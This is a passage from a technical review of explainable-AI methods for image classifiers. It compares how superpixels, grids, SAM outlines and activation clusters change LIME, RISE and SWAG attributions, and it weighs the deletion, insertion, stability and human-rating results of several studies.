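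Boubekki and colleagues also ran a deletion test in reverse order, hiding the least important pixels first. A good explanation should keep the class score high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. They used ResNet18 and 1,000 test images from STL-10, set hidden pixels to zero and rescaled every curve to start at 1 and end at 0. They also searched for the best possible order with a greedy algorithm, which optimises the score one segment at a time:

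| Order of removal | Pixel by pixel | SLIC segments | NAS segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.7% | 42.1% | 46.9% |
| LRP | 25.1% | 69.3% | 61.3% |
| Greedy search | – | 87.8% | 91.1% |

Of the other three maps, two scored 5 to 6 points higher with NAS than with SLIC, and the third scored the same with both. Over all five maps, NAS averages 64.0% and SLIC 62.5%. LRP's score rose sharply with both methods, and more with SLIC, which suggests that averaging over regions of almost any shape helps on this test and that the placement of the boundaries matters much less.

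The greedy search exposed a problem with the score. In two of three example images it hid the main object last, as expected, but in the third it hid a bird first, and the network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole. An explanation that ranked the bird as least important would therefore have scored well. This problem, and the similar scores for two very different segmentations, led Boubekki and colleagues to doubt the score.

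One image cannot show how often this happens, but the problem may be worse for segments that fit objects closely, because hiding such a segment leaves the object's exact outline. Hiding a SLIC segment that contains half a wing and some sky reveals less about the object's shape. The reversed test may therefore give activation segments better results for the wrong reason, while the usual deletion test may give them worse results because the classifier's score stays high after the most important segment is hidden.

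### Adding attribution to the clusters

Clustering activations groups image regions that the network represents similarly, but it does not measure how much each group affects the prediction. Attribution methods can estimate this, though different methods can give different scores. Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations of all the STL-10 training images of birds into ten groups shared across images. One group covered heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, as well as a photographer's watermark. On correctly classified test images, LRP gave this group an average importance of 0.328, compared with 0.182 for the others. Integrated gradients scored it about the same as the others (0.446 and 0.441), and Grad-CAM++ scored it lower (0.367 and 0.428).

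The 2026 method of Boubekki and Clemmensen keeps the two questions apart. It learns clusters for each class from the activations of a ResNet34 and uses them to segment new images. It then scores each location in the last layer by how well its activations align with the class weights:

$$\text{att}(h_r, c_j) = \frac{h_r \cdot c_j}{\|c_j\|^2}$$

To get a finer map, the method upsamples these scores to the previous layer's grid, averages them within each segment found there, and repeats this for earlier layers. The segments show which areas the network represents similarly, and the scores show which of those areas support the class.

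Boubekki and Clemmensen measured how much class information the clusters hold by assigning each image to the class whose clusters cover most of it. The table gives the accuracy on test images:

| Classifier | STL-10 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Clusters from the last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters from the last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Including earlier blocks gives more detailed segments, but accuracy on birds is then 26 points below the original network's. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as slight. Even the clusters from the last block form a new classifier, which could reach the original network's answers in a different way. The experiments do not include deletion or insertion tests, so it is unknown whether these scored segments are more faithful than SLIC segments scored with the same map.

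Segments are not importance-aware if they are clustered from the activations of a network other than the one being explained. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) explains a model that answers questions about images, but it draws the regions by clustering features from DINOv3, a separate vision model. Such regions may follow objects well and make an explanation easier to read, but their boundaries would not change if the explained model were replaced with another that uses the same grid.

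## How much the choice of segments changes an explanation

On ImageNet, adding attribution to SWAG's clustering improved the deletion score by 0.008 to 0.024. Whether that is a large improvement depends on how much explanations change when researchers swap one appearance-only segmentation for another. Several groups have measured that change in studies separate from SWAG.

### Malaria cells and LIME's default segments

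An early comparison used medical images. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet50 to tell infected blood cells from healthy ones, with 96.4% accuracy on test images. They chose 100 infected cells that each showed a single sign of malaria and marked the sign by hand. The network classified 85 of them as infected. For those, the researchers ran LIME with different segmentations and compared its top segment with the marked area, using the Jaccard coefficient (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together):

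| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Shift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick Shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Compact Watershed treats a map of edge strength as a landscape and floods it from a set of starting points, with a distance penalty that keeps the segments compact. Schallner and colleagues warn that its small, even segments might do worse where the relevant feature is large and irregular.

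Only the first row uses default settings. The researchers tuned the rest to maximise the overlap itself. Tuning raised Quick Shift's overlap by 0.37, while the tuned algorithms differ by at most 0.12, so the settings seem to have mattered more than the algorithm.

The overlap measures how well an explanation matches the area a person marked, and tuning the settings to increase it makes it a worse test of whether the explanation is faithful to the network. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, the tuning would have rejected a setting that revealed this, because the explanation would have missed the marked area.

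### Segmentation beside the other choices in RISE

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured faithfulness instead, and varied the other parts of the method along with the segments. They started from RISE and recombined its parts with those of similar methods, which gave more than 300 versions. The choices were:

- **Segments:** a 7 × 7 grid, or SLIC with 49 starting centres.
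- **Samples:** hide one segment at a time, hide all but one, hide each segment with probability one half, or work inwards from the images with the fewest and the most segments hidden (which they call entropic sampling).
- **Number of samples:** 50, 400, or the several thousand that RISE originally used.
- **Formula for the region score:** for example, LIME's linear fit, or RISE's average output over the samples in which the segment is visible.
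- **Smoothing:** one score for the whole segment, or scores that blend into each other near the borders.

RISE normally gets soft-edged masks by enlarging a coarse grid, which does not work for irregular segments. Pihlgren and Främling therefore blurred the masks with a Gaussian filter. On the grid, blurring gave almost the same results as enlarging, so the blur does not explain the differences between the grid and SLIC.

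They explained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and scored each version by its symmetric relevance gain (SRG). This combines the usual deletion test with the reversed one:

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least important first}} - A_{\text{most important first}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the deletion curve for that order. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores about zero. If grey patches confuse the classifier, both curves fall, so the subtraction removes part of the effect. The measure comes from *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher et al., 2024), which reports that it ranked explanations consistently across 40 ways of hiding pixels.

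The table gives SRG in per cent, averaged over the networks and sampling schemes. PDA (prediction difference analysis) scores a segment by the average drop in the output when it is hidden:

| Segments | Scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | one per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | blended | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | one per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
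| SLIC | blended | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per segment, SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, about twice the largest difference between the four formulas. This supports the paper's claim that segmentation matters more than the choice of method, which is what people usually compare. With blended scores, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the formulas differ.

Sampling matters more than either. With RISE's formula, going from 50 random samples to 400 raised the average score from 16.0 to 22.9, and several thousand raised it to 25.6. Entropic sampling with 400 samples reached only 15.0. The formula can also matter a lot when there are few samples. With 50 random samples, LIME's linear fit scored 6.8 and RISE's formula scored 16.0, probably because a linear model with up to 49 coefficients and a constant can fit 50 samples exactly, including their noise.

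### Text boxes on scanned pages

Superpixels did better than a grid on photographs, but Telnoff and colleagues found the opposite on scanned documents. They trained a ResNet50 on 320,000 pages of 16 types and used LIME to explain its output for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. Besides the insertion and deletion scores, they measured consistency, the rank correlation between repeated LIME runs with new random samples, and $R^2$, which shows how well LIME's linear model fits the classifier's outputs:

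| Segments | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Shift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
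| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Quick Shift has the second-best deletion score of all the segmentations tested, but the worst insertion score. The two scores are almost equal, so the order of the segments hardly matters, perhaps because a few irregular black patches are enough to change the classifier's prediction.

Telnoff and colleagues say superpixels fail because they break up a page's text blocks and tables, so LIME has to estimate scores for many fragments that mean little by themselves. But the most consistent segmentation is a plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the page's content. Consistency falls as the number of segments rises, whatever their shape, so much of the grid's advantage over superpixels probably comes from having fewer scores to estimate.

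Another advantage of using only the text boxes as segments is that LIME apparently never hides the paper, ruled lines and pictures around them. Adding the rest of the page as a single segment cuts the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. The study presents this version's $R^2$, the highest of all, as a strength but does not discuss these two scores. Evidently, a linear model can fit the outputs well and still produce an explanation that ranks the regions badly.

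The printed identification codes, a known shortcut for these classifiers, give a more direct test. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes because it uses only pages where they ranked the code first, but someone looking for this shortcut with SLIC would probably have missed it on most of those pages.

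### Outlines from a separate vision model

For photographs, the counterpart of a text box is an outline around an object. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, took such outlines from SAM (Segment Anything), a large model trained to outline whatever a photograph contains. Their method, DSEG-LIME, has five steps:

1. Prompt SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points to outline everything in the image.
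2. Discard outlines smaller than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange overlapping outlines in a tree, for example with a door under its car, and keep the top level.
4. Give each uncovered area to the nearest segment.
5. Run LIME on the result.

The segmentation does not use model importance. Knab and colleagues compared its segments with four kinds of superpixel on 100 selected images, three of which were synthetic. They tuned the superpixel methods to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per image. Each explanation showed up to three segments.

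Two of their tests look at the explanation as a whole. The deletion check counts the images on which hiding the explanation changes the prediction, and the preservation check counts those on which the explanation alone preserves it. The table compares SAM with SLIC, using ordinary LIME:

| Network | Deletion check, SAM | Deletion check, SLIC | Preservation, SAM | Preservation, SLIC | Area shown, SAM | Area shown, SLIC |
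|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 77 | 74 | 17% | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 48 | 42 | 22% | 17% |
| Vision transformer | 82 | 74 | 37 | 27 | 20% | 15% |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 | 23% | 19% |

SAM's segments do better in every pair, though by very different amounts, and always show more of the image. On EfficientNetB4, watershed superpixels beat SAM's segments on preservation (79 images) while showing only 12% of the image.

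A third test removes segments in order of importance, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changes, and measures the area under the confidence curve. On EfficientNetB4, ordinary LIME did worse with SAM than with SLIC (1.12 compared with 0.81, where lower is better). With three modified versions of LIME, SAM's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC's barely changed. The paper does not explain why the version of LIME affects the score so much more with SAM than with SLIC. Areas above 1 suggest that the test counts steps rather than the share of pixels removed, which would favour large segments.

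The way LIME hid the segments may also have helped SAM. Knab and colleagues filled each hidden segment with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that this hides less from a classifier than a single fixed colour, especially when the image has many small segments, because small segments are already nearly uniform. Filling with the average colour removes a dog's eyes and fur if the whole dog is one segment, but changes little if the segment is a patch of brown fur.

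To test stability, the researchers repeated each explanation 16 times and measured how much LIME's coefficients varied. On EfficientNetB4, the standard deviation averaged 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 with SLIC. On ResNet-101, it averaged 0.021 with SAM and 0.019 with SLIC. The researchers argue that SAM's segments become more stable than superpixels as the number of segments grows, but these averages show no clear advantage.

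In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, people strongly preferred the object-shaped segments. SAM's explanations averaged 4.16 out of 5 and received 60% of the top ratings. The averages were 3.25 for the Felzenszwalb algorithm, 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for Quick Shift. But the researchers had asked which pictures best explained the concept the model had predicted, such as "airplane". A clean cut-out of the aeroplane would be a good answer even if the classifier had recognised it by the runway. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

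### Evidence hidden inside an object

Even when the classifier relies on the object, a segment around all of it cannot show which part mattered. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that with many samples, LIME's score for a segment resembles the sum of integrated gradients over its pixels. Suppose a swan covers 2,000 pixels and the classifier uses only the head, where 100 pixels have an attribution of 0.01 each. The sum is 1, the same as if every pixel of the swan had an attribution of 0.0005. LIME would give the swan about the same score in both cases, and the user would see the same picture.

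Knab and colleagues give a real example in which EfficientNetB4 classified a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra. The explanation first highlighted the whole animal. After they split the animal into the parts that SAM had found, the explanation highlighted the striped areas.

This second stage, which splits segments by importance as ShapBPT does, reduced most of the faithfulness scores. With ordinary LIME on EfficientNetB4, the deletion check fell from 72 images to 45, close to SLIC's 39, and preservation fell from 77 to 63, below SLIC's 74. The area shown hardly changed (from 17% to 16%). The scores probably fell because the three chosen parts no longer cover the whole object, so the classifier can still recognise it from what remains. If so, much of the original advantage came from removing entire objects, which would change most predictions whichever part the classifier used.

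SAM can also fail to find the object. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single segment, so LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC's segments still allowed a partial explanation.

### Stability between separately trained networks

Repeating LIME on the same network tests only the effect of random sampling. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* examines whether gradient maps stay similar when the network itself is trained again on different data. It defines the error of a map as its distance from the map of an ideal network, one trained with unlimited data:

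$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert I(f_{\hat\theta}, x) - I(f_{\theta^*}, x) \right\rVert$$

Here $I$ is the attribution map of image $x$, $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the trained network and $f_{\theta^*}$ the ideal one. The paper proves that averaging both maps over the same segments never increases this error, and that the squared error falls by

$$\mathcal{L}^2_{\text{pixels}} - \mathcal{L}^2_{\text{segments}} = \sum_{S} |S| \cdot \operatorname{Var}\left(\nabla (f_{\hat\theta} - f_{\theta^*})(x)\big|_S\right)$$

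For example, suppose the two maps differ by 3, −1, 1 and 1 at four pixels, so the squared error is 12. If the first two pixels form one segment and the last two form another, the average difference in each segment is 1. Averaging the maps within these segments therefore reduces the squared error to 4.

The proof holds for any fixed grouping, even a random one. A single segment covering the whole image would be extremely stable but give the user no information. The ideal network is also different from the one being explained. The researchers accept that this kind of stability matters less to someone debugging a particular network, because the explanation should show that network's quirks.

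It also requires both networks to use the same segments. Importance-aware segments break this condition, because each network draws its own. Suppose two networks assign slightly different attributions to three neighbouring pixels, and each splits them into two segments where its own map changes most:

| Segments | First network | Second network | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pixel maps) | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 6, 10 | 2.0 |
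| Same for both, split after the second pixel | 2, 2, 10 | 3, 3, 10 | 1.4 |
| Each network's own | 2, 2, 10 | 0, 8, 8 | 6.6 |

Using the same segments brings the maps closer together, while using separate segments more than triples the distance between them. SWAG I+G could therefore be less stable than basic SWAG in this sense, although a large colour term would keep the segment boundaries in place.

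The researchers trained separate ResNet18 networks on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10 and compared two ready-made EfficientNet-B0 networks on ImageNet. Averaging over superpixels made the maps considerably more alike for almost every attribution method, partly because the two averaged maps automatically share every outline. The averaged maps were also more stable than explanations from LIME and XRAI, which the researchers attribute to the averaged maps' fixed segments. The example is consistent with this explanation, but XRAI also uses a different attribution map and ranking rule.

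The paper's faithfulness test is more useful for judging the size of SWAG's gains, because it compares superpixels with equal numbers of squares and random groups of pixels. These are the results for 200 ImageNet photographs:

| Attribution map | Deletion, pixels | Deletion, superpixels | Deletion, squares | Deletion, random groups | Insertion, superpixels | Insertion, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
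| Gradient | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.629 | 0.580 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.212 | 0.644 | 0.618 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.637 | 0.609 |

Segments that follow colour edges instead of a grid improve the deletion score by 0.05 to 0.10. In SWAG, segments that follow the attribution map instead of colour improved it by only about another 0.02. The comparison is rough because the networks and segment sizes differ, but most of the benefit of well-placed boundaries seems to be available without using the model to place them. The choice of superpixel algorithm made little difference.

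### What each study tested

The five studies differ in what they count as a better explanation:

| Study | Faithfulness | Stability | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schallner and colleagues | – | – | overlap with hand-marked areas |
| Pihlgren and Främling | SRG | – | – |
| Knab and colleagues | deletion and preservation | repeated runs and added noise | ratings by 87 people |
| *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* | deletion and insertion | separately trained networks | – |
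| Telnoff and colleagues | deletion, insertion and $R^2$ | repeated runs | – |

None of these comparisons includes segments drawn from the explained network's attribution map or activations. XRAI, in the stability comparison, and the second stage of DSEG-LIME come closest, but they merge or split existing segments. The effect of gradient-based segments on LIME's stability is also unknown, because Hartley and colleagues tested such segments only on deletion.
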